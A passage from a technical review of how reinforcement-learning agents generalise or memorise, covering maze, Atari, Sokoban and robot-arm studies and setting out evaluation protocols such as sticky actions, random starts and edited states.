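Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in mazes. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They also trained agents with the cheese at random positions within a larger region around the corner. As this region grew, the agents found the cheese in new places more often, but position still influenced them until the region was quite large.

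In another maze experiment, the goal was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not find it by learning a direction or position. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line was in its way. It mostly followed the colour of its old goal, although colour had been no better a guide than shape during training.

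### A contest between the cheese and the corner

Mini and colleagues studied one of these maze agents more closely. It had trained on 100,000 mazes with the cheese somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. Their maps use arrows to show the direction the policy favours on every square. Near the cheese, the arrows usually lead to it. Elsewhere they mostly lead towards the top right, although in some mazes they stop short of the corner.

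The two tendencies conflict at a *decision square*, the junction where the route to the cheese separates from the route to the corner. Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and excluded those that had no decision square or had the cheese in its old training area. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239.

Researchers also edited the network's internal activity. They recorded the activity in one layer at the start of a maze, with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference each time the agent acted. In 100 mazes, this substantially reduced the probability of turning towards the cheese at the junction. A similar edit, based on a maze with a path further into the top right, made the agent more likely to go that way. These results show that the network processes the influences of the cheese and the top-right path at least partly separately. But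 adding the cheese difference instead of subtracting it had no effect on the agent's choice, so the subtraction probably stops the network from detecting the cheese rather than changing the strength of a general "desire for cheese".

### What predicts the choice

If the agent chose between the cheese and the corner by planning, only the number of steps to each should matter. Mini and colleagues tested this with logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several measurements. They found three distances that helped predict whether the agent would reach the cheese. Using all three gave an accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would.

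| Distance | Accuracy alone | Coefficient in the joint model | Joint accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top right square, straight line | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Junction to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Junction to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The negative coefficients mean that the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the distance was greater. Mini and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the sizes of the coefficients. They rely more on the signs, which stayed the same when they repeated the analysis on different parts of the data.

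The strongest predictor was the cheese's distance from the corner, so the agent was not simply going to the nearest object. Cheese had more influence when it was near where it had always been in training. Co-author monte m plotted this relationship in an online comment. The agent always found the cheese when it was inside the 5-by-5 training area, and its success rate fell unevenly as the cheese was placed further away. monte m added that the plot does not prove that distance causes the change.

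The number of steps to the cheese almost certainly matters too. Mini and colleagues edited a maze to lengthen the route from the junction to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same. The policy then became far less likely to turn towards the cheese.

The effect of the straight-line distance from the junction is less certain. This distance has a correlation of 0.886 with the number of steps, so the regression can hardly separate their effects. In a follow-up post on the statistics, Peli Grietzer reports that leaving this distance out made no difference in a second batch of 10,000 rollouts. Mini and colleagues also examined 13 agents trained with cheese regions of different sizes. The coefficients for the other two distances were negative in all 13 agents, but the coefficient for this distance was zero in three and positive in one.

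If the effect is real, the agent responds partly to how close the cheese looks, even when a wall makes the route long. Grietzer argues that this would rule out a simple planner with one fixed value for the cheese, another for the corner and a preference for earlier rewards. Grietzer's preferred description is that several learned habits compete, and the situation determines how strong each one is. But Grietzer concedes that a more elaborate set of values might explain the two well-supported effects. For example, the agent might behave as if it received a reward at every step for being near the corner and did not know that eating the cheese ends the game. Nobody had tested that model when Grietzer's post appeared.

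### Few levels and too little variation are different problems

The cheese agent learned from 100,000 mazes, so its failure differs from that of an agent trained on ten. The position of the cheese varied too little across those mazes, but the agent could still find its way through a new one. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent trained in too few different environments to memorise sequences of actions instead, and to be unable to navigate new environments.

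One test in a small grid used an agent's moves to calculate the probability that it was heading for some goal rather than following an arbitrary fixed policy. The probability was 99.99% for an agent that reliably went to where the goal used to be, and 7% for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

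In both cases, several rules earn full reward in training, but only some of them work elsewhere. When there are few levels, a rule that fails elsewhere can fit every training level by chance. Suppose an image has 1,000 independent yes-or-no features that are irrelevant to the game, and each has an even chance of matching the correct first move in any one level. With ten training levels, a given feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching in all of them, so there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 1,000 does. With 20 levels, that chance falls to about 0.1%.

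Adding levels therefore soon eliminates accidental rules of this sort. It does not eliminate "go right" if the generator always puts the coin on the right, because that rule works in every level, whether there are ten or 100,000. Only levels with the coin elsewhere can correct it. The CoinRun and cheese maze results show how an agent behaves after learning a misleading rule, but not how often training on few levels produces one.

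### Agents trained on one or two goal objects

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, May 2026) examines how agents choose between objects when their training does not determine which to choose. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Each rollout used a new maze of 8 by 8 cells, so the agents could not succeed by memorising mazes. They received a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for every other step.

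Of the 108 agents, 12 learned a single goal object and 96 learned one object and then another. Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 rollouts for each pair. Some objects had colours or shapes the agents had never seen.

The choices were consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system from chess, and calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs. Excluding near ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure is an average over a larger group of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

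Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, probably because the walls were also black. The balance depends on the particular colours and shapes, which is why the agent could still choose the yellow gem over the red line. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects.

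Agents trained on one goal and then another still tended to pursue features of the first, even when the second goal did not share them. If the two goals had a feature in common, the agents became more attracted to it and learned less about the new one.

Brown and Young explain these results with a model that they call *latent policy gradients*. It describes each agent with ten numbers, from which it calculates how attractive every colour and shape is, and simulates how training changes them. Training on one object also makes others more attractive, to the extent that the network treats their features as similar. If all values start at zero, the share of the trained goal's value that carries over to another object is

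(similarity of the other object to the goal) / (similarity of the goal to itself).

The similarity of two objects is the sum of the similarities between their features. The table applies this formula to the similarities that Brown and Young estimated.

| Trained goal | New object with the same shape | New object with the same colour |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Blue cross: 63% | Red ring: 25% |
| Red diamond | Blue diamond: 42% | Red ring: 47% |

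The model thus reproduces the switch from shape to colour. Fitted to all 298 agents, it predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of the pairs that were not nearly tied. A version that used only the most recent goal reached 77.28%. A version that left out the order of the goals reached 87.10%, almost as high as the full model. The goals an agent has learned therefore matter, but their order explains little of the overall variation.

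Each agent came from a single training run, and all used the same network design and algorithm. Brown and Young also did not analyse how distance affects the choice, so their results show which objects attract an agent but not whether it favours the closer one.

### Moving the object

An evaluator can test whether an agent has a local preference by moving the attractive object while keeping everything else fixed. In the diamond maze, the evaluator could place the agent in an open corridor with both diamonds to its left and the key to its right, then move the key one square at a time and record the agent's probability of choosing "right" at each distance. The evaluator should use a planner to confirm that "left" is the best action at every distance. The numbers below are invented.

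| Steps from agent to key | Probability of a step towards the key | Chance of walking straight onto it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The last column is the product of the probabilities of each remaining step to the key. From three steps away, it is 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.25. Only the final step onto the key has a regret of 2.0, because the agent could turn back before then, but the curve shows where the agent starts to be drawn to the key. An agent two steps away loses at least 0.63 × 2.0 = 1.26 on average.

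The evaluator also needs the probability of "right" with the key removed. If that is 0.15, the key has no measurable influence from five steps away. A curve that stays high at every distance would suggest that the agent heads for the key however far away it is. Mirroring the maze tests whether the agent simply tends to go right, because an agent attracted by the key should now go left.

Moving an object can change more than one distance. When the cheese moves away from a junction, for example, it may also move away from the top right corner, and its distance from that corner had a stronger influence on Mini and colleagues' agent. Changing the walls instead can lengthen the route to the object without moving it. The agent's first step at the junction is also a better measure of its preference than whether it arrives. As Peli Grietzer notes in a post, an agent that samples its actions has more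 chances to go astray on a longer route, so it may arrive less often even if its preference is unchanged.

To check whether the preference is linked to memorisation, the evaluator can repeat the test at matched positions in training and held-out mazes. If the agent walks past the key in training mazes but takes it too early in held-out ones, it learned to collect the diamonds first only in the mazes it trained on. If it takes the key too early in both, it never learned to leave the key until last.

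## Which changes to a familiar environment expose memorisation?

A new level differs from the training levels in many ways at once, so when an agent fails there, an evaluator can't tell which difference caused the failure. The evaluator can instead make a small change to a level the agent plays well. The mildest tests interfere with some of the agent's actions. Stronger tests start the agent in an unfamiliar place, and the strongest alter the level itself.

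### Brute and sticky actions

The mildest tests come from research on Atari games. The Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on these games, originally had almost no randomness. A game always began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same result. A program could therefore get a high score by finding one good sequence of actions and repeating it.

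*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called Brute, which stores every sequence of actions it has tried in a tree, together with the rewards. Brute follows the best sequence so far and occasionally tries a random action to find a better sequence. It never learns to interpret the screen, yet in an earlier evaluation it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

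Machado and colleagues introduced *sticky actions* to defeat such programs. At each step, the environment repeats the previous action with a fixed probability, usually 0.25, instead of carrying out the new one. This matters only when the agent switches actions. A sequence with 10 switches has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of running as planned, and one with 20 switches has about a 0.3% chance. After the first unplanned repeat, Brute is usually in a situation that its tree does not contain.

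The table compares Brute with DQN, which chooses its actions from the screen image.

| Average score | Brute, no randomness | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no randomness | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

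With sticky actions, Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%. But the agents tested with sticky actions had also trained with them, so the table shows that DQN can learn despite sticky actions, but not how a DQN agent trained without them would cope.

### Agent-1 passes one test and fails another

Zhang and colleagues tested agents that had trained without sticky actions, including Agent-1, which had learned on ten mazes and never left its corner in a new one. In one of its training mazes, Agent-1 normally collected both diamonds and the key in about 32 steps. With a stickiness of 0.25, it needed about 46 steps but still collected everything and lost only 0.03 to wall penalties. When a repeated action pushed it one square too far up, it came back down and tried again.

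Agent-1 solved this maze even at a stickiness of 0.99. In this version, the environment repeats the action the agent *chose* one step earlier, so nearly every choice still takes effect, one step late. This delay does little harm in a corridor, where the right move usually stays the same from one square to the next. Zhang and colleagues also tried repeating the action the environment last *carried out*. A single action can then persist for many steps, and at 0.99 every agent failed because it could hardly move. Machado and colleagues' description fits this second version, although their formula could describe either.

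Neither version exposed the memorisation. In the open-room mazes, Zhang and colleagues raised the stickiness from 0 to 1 for agents trained on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels. Scores on training levels followed almost the same curve in all four cases, even though returns on held-out levels differed greatly.

A *random start* did expose Agent-1's memorisation. Zhang and colleagues placed it in the bottom right corner of the same training maze and left everything else unchanged. It stayed in that corner for all 200 steps, walked into walls about 134 times and collected nothing, for a return of −2.34. From the same square, Agent-2, which had trained on 10,000 levels, collected a diamond and the key in about ten steps. It did not collect the other diamond, but it could clearly navigate the maze from there.

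Zhang and colleagues explain this contrast by comparing Agent-1's policy to a "soft" lookup table. A lookup table lists the action to take in each state, and in a soft one each entry also works for slightly different states. Agent-1 sampled its actions during training, so it often strayed a square or two from its best route and learned how to return. Sticky actions cause similar detours. A distant starting square can put the agent in states it has seldom or never visited, where no entry applies.

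An evaluator could measure how far the memorised behaviour extends by starting the agent one square from its usual route, then two, then three, and plotting the share of rollouts it solves at each distance. A sharp drop would mark the edge of the familiar region.

Testing with random starts can also fail to expose memorisation. In the open-room mazes, agents trained on only ten levels kept high scores on those levels with random starts, sticky actions or both, although they did badly on new levels. An open room has no dead ends and an agent crosses much of the floor in training, so probably few starting squares are unfamiliar. Using random starts in training does not prevent memorisation either. It improved returns on new levels a little, but the agents could still memorise mazes with random rewards.

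### Atari games where a slip is costly

Sticky actions hurt some neural agents. In *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Norton (2026) trained three agents on Breakout without randomness and then tested them with a stickiness of 0.25. The agents lost between 41% and 93% of their reward. Their networks were unusual because the image-processing layers kept their random initial weights and only the later layers learned.

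The game probably matters as much as the network. An agent in a maze can walk back after a wrong step, but an agent in Breakout can lose the ball if it moves the paddle too late. Sticky actions could explain part of the drop simply by making the game harder. However, similar networks learned to play competently when Norton raised the stickiness gradually during training, so the game is still playable with sticky actions.

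Random starts are harder to arrange in Atari games than in mazes, because an evaluator cannot easily place the player at an arbitrary position. Instead, evaluators usually make the agent do nothing for a random number of steps at the beginning. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) reports that most implementations still use the limit of 30 steps that DQN's developers chose in 2015. Machado and colleagues point out that this delay has no effect in Freeway, and that programs like Brute still do well because the game is just as predictable once play begins.

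Another option is to start the agent from a position in a game that a person played. This moves the agent further from its own routes but makes scores harder to compare. For example, an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong may no longer be able to score the full 21 points.

### Positions that normal play can never produce

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, divide states into three groups:

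- *On-policy* states are those the agent reaches with more than a tiny probability when it plays from the usual start.
- *Off-policy* states are those it does not normally reach, although a different player could.
- *Unreachable* states obey the rules of the game, but no sequence of actions leads to them from the usual start.

Suppose an agent on a grid starts halfway up the left edge and every move takes it one column to the right. It can never get to the top left corner, but if an evaluator places it there, it can still reach the goal.

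Unreachable states have a practical advantage over off-policy states because they are certain to be new to the agent. An agent may have visited an off-policy state while exploring during training, and an evaluator without the training records cannot rule this out.

Witty and colleagues used Amidar, an Atari game in which players move along a grid of lines and earn reward the first time they complete each line segment. Touching any of the five enemies ends the game. They wrote their own version, Intervenidar, in which an evaluator can edit the board, the player and the enemies separately, and trained a DQN agent on the unedited game.

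In the main example, filling in one line segment before the game began cut the agent's reward by an order of magnitude, even though it left the board slightly closer to completion.

They also systematically tested five kinds of edit. A low score after an edit could mean the edit made the game harder, so they trained a separate agent on each edited version for comparison. The table shows how well these agents did.

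| Edit before the game starts | Comparison agent's reward, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Add one vertical line segment | 94% |
| Move one enemy 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74% |
| Remove one to four enemies | 14% |
| Fill in one to four line segments | 77% |
| Start the player in a random place | 90% |

The original agent did worst with filled segments and with random player positions. It mostly stood still, and the game often ended before it had completed a single segment. The comparison agents earned 77% and 90% of the baseline reward with these two edits, so the edited games were playable. But even an agent trained without enemies earned only 14%, even though removing enemies should make the game easier. A low score after that edit is therefore weak evidence of what the original agent had memorised.

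One possible reason for the agent's brittleness is that the enemies follow a fixed timetable. In training, the agent could have used their positions to estimate how far the game had progressed, and so where the player would normally be and which segments it would have filled. A random player position or a segment filled in advance breaks this pattern. Witty and colleagues did not test this explanation.

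In the tests of off-policy states, the agent took over from human players or from other trained agents, or took 10 or 20 random actions in the middle of a game. It handled these states better than the unreachable ones, after which games were consistently shorter.

The agent also gave no sign of expecting to do badly. Witty and colleagues compared its estimate of its future reward, v̂(s), with the reward it actually went on to collect, v_π(s):

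value estimate error = v̂(s) − v_π(s).

An agent that estimates it will collect 30 but collects 3 has an error of 27. In the unedited game, the errors were small, and the estimates were too high about as often as they were too low. In off-policy and unreachable states, the estimates were always too high, and the error was largest where the agent earned least, so an evaluator could not have used these estimates as a warning. The activity in the network's last layer was more informative, because in the two worst tests it was far from anything the network had produced during training.

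Witty and colleagues then looked for training changes that would make the agent less brittle. The most effective was to begin each training game with 50 random actions. The resulting agent earned almost twice as much reward as the original after taking over from human players and in all five kinds of edited game. When they moved an enemy, it performed almost as well as the agent trained specifically for that edit. The random actions gave the agent more varied positions on the same board without adding new boards, so much of the original failure must have come from how little of the game the agent had seen. Smaller fully connected layers also helped, and stopping before the training score levelled off helped slightly.

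### An extra pellet and an inverted formation

Annasamy and Sycara (2019), in *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, designed their edits after examining the network's internals. Their DQN variant stores 20 reference patterns for each action and links each pattern to a fixed return between −25 and 25. The network compares its internal representation of the current screen with these patterns, gives closer matches more weight, and computes each action's value as the weighted average of the returns. Confidence in that value is high when nearly all the weight falls on one pattern.

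A second part of the network can turn a stored pattern back into an image. For Ms. Pac-Man, the images contained yellow blobs in many places, which Annasamy and Sycara took to be remembered positions of Ms. Pac-Man. This suggested that the agent chose its actions by recognising where she was and made little use of what was around her.

Annasamy and Sycara placed an extra pellet right beside a route the agent had followed in training. The agent ignored the pellet and continued with its usual actions, at first with extremely high confidence. They concluded that the network's representation of the screen probably did not include the pellet. However, a single pellet is worth little, so ignoring it is not necessarily a serious mistake.

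Annasamy and Sycara give a clearer example from Space Invaders. The agent had learned to clear a triangular formation of enemy ships by shooting from the far left. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent again shot from the left but failed to clear the ships.

Annasamy and Sycara chose these examples by hand, so the examples show that such failures exist but not how common they are. They also tried to measure how well the stored images explain the agent's behaviour. At each step, they compared the current screen with the images, worked out which action the closest matches favoured, and checked whether the agent took it. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent took the favoured action about 31% of the time, compared with about 11% for random choices among nine actions. They would have needed 80% to 90% agreement to conclude that the agent was memorising arrangements of objects. The low agreement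 may be partly due to flaws in the images, because the network was never trained to turn these patterns into pictures. Either way, the edited games are better evidence than the images.

### Making Atari games easier

Edits that make a game easier are especially useful for exposing memorisation, because added difficulty can't explain a lower score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) created more than 200 variations of Atari games, mostly simplifications, by changing values in the games' memory. For example, they stopped all the cars in Freeway, a game where a chicken has to cross a busy road.

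Blüml and colleagues' version of Pong shows how changing a game can reveal what an agent relies on. The computer opponent normally follows the ball up and down, so its paddle indicates the ball's height. They froze the opponent whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The ball behaved as before, but an agent that had learned to watch the opponent's paddle could no longer tell where to go.

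Several kinds of agent were tested on 15 games with one variation each. IMPALA was the most robust of the agents that learn directly from the screen image, but even its performance fell by more than half in 10 games. Agents that first pick out the objects on the screen generally coped better, especially with changes of colour. The best of these, SCoBots, lost less than 30% in 9 games but had large drops in some of the others. All the agents had trained with sticky actions, at a stickiness of 0.25, and this did not prevent the drops.

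About 130 people played the same games. Each practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. People did better on the variation in 13 of the games, so those variations were easier for them. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players may have been tired, or may themselves have learned safe routes that did not work in the new maze.

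A large drop in score when a game is made easier doesn't prove that the agent memorised particular states. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to reach her joey, but agents tend to fight monkeys for points instead. Removing the monkeys may lower an agent's score because it learned the wrong goal, like the agent that collected keys it did not need.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) made such edits easier by rewriting more than 45 Atari games from scratch. Evaluators can now change things that editing the game's memory could not, such as where the ladders are in Kangaroo. In October 2026 they reported that PPO agents' scores in 15 games fell after most edits, including some that only made the game easier or replaced an object's image. They warn that some edits are not meaningful tests because they also change the goal, the difficulty or the best way to play.

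### Reaching for an object that is no longer there

Researchers have found similar behaviour in robot models that receive camera images and a written instruction. The tests work in the same way, but these models learn mainly by imitating demonstrations, not through reinforcement learning, so the results are weak evidence of how common the problem is in reinforcement-learning agents.

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) edited scenes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. LIBERO normally tests models on their training tasks with the objects moved only very slightly, and the models succeeded in over 90% of attempts. When Zhou and colleagues moved the objects further, success fell to near zero for most models, although the tasks were still physically possible. In one scene, they removed a bottle of salad dressing that the robot was supposed to pick up, but the robot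 still reached for the place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found a similar drop in success rate, from 95% to below 30%, after modest changes to factors such as the camera angle or the robot's starting position. Newer results are better. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the best of 14 models, π0.5, succeeded in 84.6% of the *LIBERO-Plus* tests. But when Zhou and colleagues tested π0.5 on one group of tasks with the objects moved, it succeeded only 38% of the time. A model can therefore have a good average over many kinds of change and still do very badly on one of them.

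### A protocol for edited states

The evaluator should first get a baseline by running the agent in unchanged training levels that it solves reliably. Each edited version should differ from the original in one respect, such as the starting square, one wall or one object. If the evaluator moves the player and fills in a line segment together, either change could cause a failure. It also helps to include an edit of similar size that should not matter, such as a change to a wall in a distant part of the maze. An agent that also fails after this edit may be reacting to any unfamiliar image.

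Next, the evaluator needs to check that the edited level is solvable and find its maximum return, which may have changed. In the diamond maze, removing one diamond lowers the maximum from 2.1 to 1.1. A planning program can calculate the maximum for a maze, and human players can provide a reference score for an Atari game. An evaluator can still learn from an impossible task by looking at what the agent does instead of whether it succeeds, as with the missing salad dressing.

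The third step is to train a comparison agent on the edited version, with the same algorithm and the same amount of practice. This agent may well memorise the edited level, but that doesn't matter, because its only purpose is to show what return is achievable. With a random player as the lower reference point, the evaluator can calculate

share retained = (agent − random player) / (comparison agent − random player),

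where each term is an average return on the edited level. Suppose the original agent averages 0.4, the random player −1.2 and the comparison agent 2.0. The share retained is 1.6/3.2 = 50%. If the comparison agent barely beats the random player, the ratio is meaningless and the evaluator should discard the edit. Training an extra agent for every edit used to be expensive, but Delfosse and colleagues' games make it much cheaper. A PPO agent can complete 100 million steps on a single graphics processor in under an hour.

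Each edited version of the environment needs many rollouts, particularly with sticky actions. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the well-trained Agent-2 lost a point because a repeated action pushed it into an object. As with probe states, the evaluator should choose all the edits before running any tests.

The evaluator should always test the agent on unedited held-out levels too, because an agent can pass every test on edited training levels and still fail in new ones. Zhang and colleagues found this with an agent that had memorised 1,000 mazes with random rewards but coped easily with a random start. If an agent instead does well on held-out levels but fails after an edit, the edit has probably created something that the level generator never produces. The agent then has a real weakness, but not one that comes from memorising its training levels.

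## What else could produce the same behaviour?

An agent that circles in one corner of a new maze, or takes the key before the diamonds, may not have memorised its training levels. Six other causes can make an agent look stuck or short-sighted, and several can affect the same agent. An evaluator can test for each one.

### Too little training

An agent that never learned the game fails in its training environments as well as in new ones, so the evaluator should check the training return first. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent that explores too little can settle on a mediocre strategy. In their maze, for example, an agent might learn to walk straight to the key on every level. They compare this to underfitting, the opposite of memorisation. More training or exploration may fix it, whereas doubling the training hardly helped the memorising agents on new levels of Heist.

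A low training return does not rule out memorisation. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. Agents trained on only 1,000 levels solved a smaller share of their training levels than agents trained on larger sets did. Guez and colleagues suggest that a large set leads the agent gradually from easy levels to hard ones, while a small set may provide too few early successes to learn from.

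Training on few levels can cause both poor learning and memorisation. To separate them, the evaluator can compare the agent's performance on training levels it solves reliably with its performance on held-out levels of the same difficulty. If the agent fails on the held-out levels, too little training cannot be the whole explanation.

### Missing information

Some agents get stuck because two places look the same to them but require different actions. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) gives an example in a small maze where four squares produce the same observation. The agent should go left in two of them and right in the other two. Without memory, an agent that always chose the same direction in these squares would never reach the goal from some starting squares. The best memoryless policy is therefore to go each way about half the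 time, which produces wandering that looks like incompetence.

Such an agent wanders in its training levels too, wherever different situations look alike. An agent with a memorised policy usually moves efficiently there.

The evaluator can also show the agent what was hidden. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, built pairs of games with the same rules, one fully visible and one partly hidden. They call the difference in return the observability gap:

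observability gap = return with everything visible − return with part hidden.

A large gap suggests the agent cannot work out the missing information from what it saw earlier. Adding memory can itself help or hurt performance, so Wang and colleagues also compare agents with and without memory on the fully visible game.

Unfamiliar observations can also contaminate an agent's memory and disturb its actions long afterwards, even when those observations are no longer relevant. The resulting behaviour could look like a trap. Clearing the memory in the middle of a stuck rollout would be a simple test for contaminated memory.

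### A wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agents ran competently past it. An evaluator can distinguish such an agent from one that has memorised its levels by building new levels with the goal in its usual place. An agent with the wrong goal should succeed, because it can handle the new layout and its own goal leads to the same place, but an agent that has memorised its levels should get lost.

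### An irrelevant visual cue

In the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, the character runs to the right and earns reward for the distance covered. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) examined agents trained on 47 levels of the game. Maps of which parts of the image influenced the agent highlighted the scoreboard, timer, clouds and background textures. These all change as the character advances, so in a familiar level they indicate how far it has got.

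Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the target training reward of 5,000. When they instead covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between training runs was 40, so the gains are probably real, but they are modest enough that the scoreboard was only part of the problem.

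The term *observational overfitting* describes an agent that relies on features of the image that have no bearing on how the game works. Song and colleagues write the observation in state s of level θ as

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

Here f(s) is the part that means the same in every level, such as the character and the monsters, and g_θ(s) is the part that varies between levels, such as the background. The function h combines them into one image. If both parts indicate the right action in training, the network can rely on either, as with the diamonds and the bomb in the maze. In a simplified control problem, Song and colleagues gave the useful part 100 numbers and the irrelevant part 1,000. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the size of the irrelevant part.

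This cause overlaps with memorisation. An agent can use a timer to decide when to jump only if the same obstacles always come at the same times, so an agent that relies on the timer has memorised something about those levels. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains an extreme case, a deterministic version of Pong with a progress bar that counts the frames. An agent can play it successfully using only the bar, and agents that saw different parts of the screen all played almost perfectly in training.

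The evaluator can find out what the agent depends on by changing appearance and layout separately. If the agent fails in a training level with new colours and backgrounds, it relies on appearance. If it fails in a new layout with familiar graphics, it has probably memorised layouts. Maps of influential pixels are a less reliable guide. *HackAtari* (2024) reports that in ordinary Pong, where agents can learn to follow the opponent's paddle, such maps highlight both paddles and the ball. An observer could conclude from them that the agent had understood the game.

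### Harder test levels

A generalisation gap is hard to interpret if the test levels are more difficult than the training levels. Guez and colleagues made a "medium" set of Sokoban levels by generating levels and keeping only those that a trained agent failed to solve in ten attempts. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) later trained an agent on 900,000 ordinary levels. It solved 99.3% of new ordinary levels but 76.6% of medium ones. Both sets were new to the agent, so the difference must come mainly from difficulty.

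Difficulty can also increase looping. In one of the puzzles in *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a graphical interface, 30% of valid moves late in unsolved attempts returned to an exact earlier state, compared with 6% in solved attempts. *LongPuzzleBench* did not match the two groups for difficulty, so the unsolved puzzles may have been harder.

An agent may also fail on held-out levels because they are harder than the training levels. Drawing both sets from the same generator largely avoids this problem. If the sets are small, the evaluator should also compare the lengths of their shortest solutions. The evaluator can also test an agent trained on many levels on the same held-out set. If that agent does well, excessive difficulty cannot explain why an agent trained on ten levels fails.

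### Loops that give the network time to compute

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their Sokoban agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The agent's network is recurrent, so it carries internal activity from one step to the next, and the agent could keep working on a solution while it walked. Guez and colleagues had already found that agents with similar networks solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when forced to stand still for a few steps at the start.

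Taufeeque and colleagues trained a linear model on the network's internal activity to predict which way each box would later move. They treated these predictions as the agent's plan. Changing the corresponding activity often changed where the agent pushed the boxes, so the plan influenced its actions.

They recorded 13,702 cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. On hard levels, they compared steps inside cycles with steps outside them at the same point in other rollouts. The F1 score, which measures how well the plan matched what the agent later did, was 51% where cycles began and 68% at the comparison steps. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step inside cycles and 0.60 outside. The agent thus tended to cycle when its plan was poor, and the plan improved faster during cycles.

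These figures alone do not prove that the agent paced in order to improve its plan. Three further experiments came closer to testing the cause:

- When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared.
- When the agent was about to begin a cycle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same route as before for at least 30 steps.
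- They trained new agents that could choose to wait at a lower cost than moving. The cheaper waiting was, the more these agents waited in place of walking in circles, while the total number of steps spent on waiting and circling stayed about the same.

The extra time mattered most in levels where making the first push too early could make the level unsolvable. In levels that the agent solved only after waiting six steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

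Not every loop had this purpose. Some loops remained after the agent was forced to wait, and Taufeeque and colleagues think a small fraction were accidental. The agent also circled until the time limit once a level had become unsolvable, so an evaluator who counted those loops would be measuring the consequences of an earlier mistake.

Later work supports the explanation but has not repeated all these tests. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a separately trained Sokoban agent also solved more medium and hard levels when it had time to wait. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced how the plan develops inside the original agent's network. The plan grows forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network discards sections that obstacles make unworkable. Erasing what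 the relevant parts of the network had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other parts cut it by 10.5%. The team found the same kind of plan in four other networks.

*Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, September 2026) compared recurrent Sokoban networks with two and four layers. The two-layer network's plans were less complete at first but caught up over the next few moves, and both networks performed almost equally well. This result confirms that such a network can spread its planning over several steps, though the paper did not study pacing.

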